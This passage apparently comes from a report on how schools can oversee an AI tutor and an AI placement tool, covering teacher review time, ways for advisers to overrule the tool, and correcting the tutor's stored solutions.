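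Schools need to timetable time for teachers to review the tutor's replies. A teacher who is expected to read 1,200 replies a week but has only one free hour can read just 180 of them, and the school would do better to decide which 180. New exercises, flagged replies and conversations that count towards a grade are sensible priorities, along with some random replies to find problems that the alerts miss.

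Finally, the adviser needs the authority to overrule the tool and a practical way to do it. If approving a placement takes one click but changing it takes a form and the head teacher's signature, busy advisers will approve more than they should. The school should also make it clear to her that the placement is her decision, because the Greek teachers who saw the AI as competent and responsible for its mark were more inclined to leave a harsh mark unchanged.

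The teacher should have authority over the tutor itself as well as its drafts. If she only deletes "add the 25% back" from one pupil's draft, the tutor will write it again for the next pupil. If she can also correct the stored solution, or suspend the exercise until the maker corrects it, she protects every pupil who has yet to reach it. She should also be able to find the pupils who have already received the wrong explanation, so that they can be told about the mistake.
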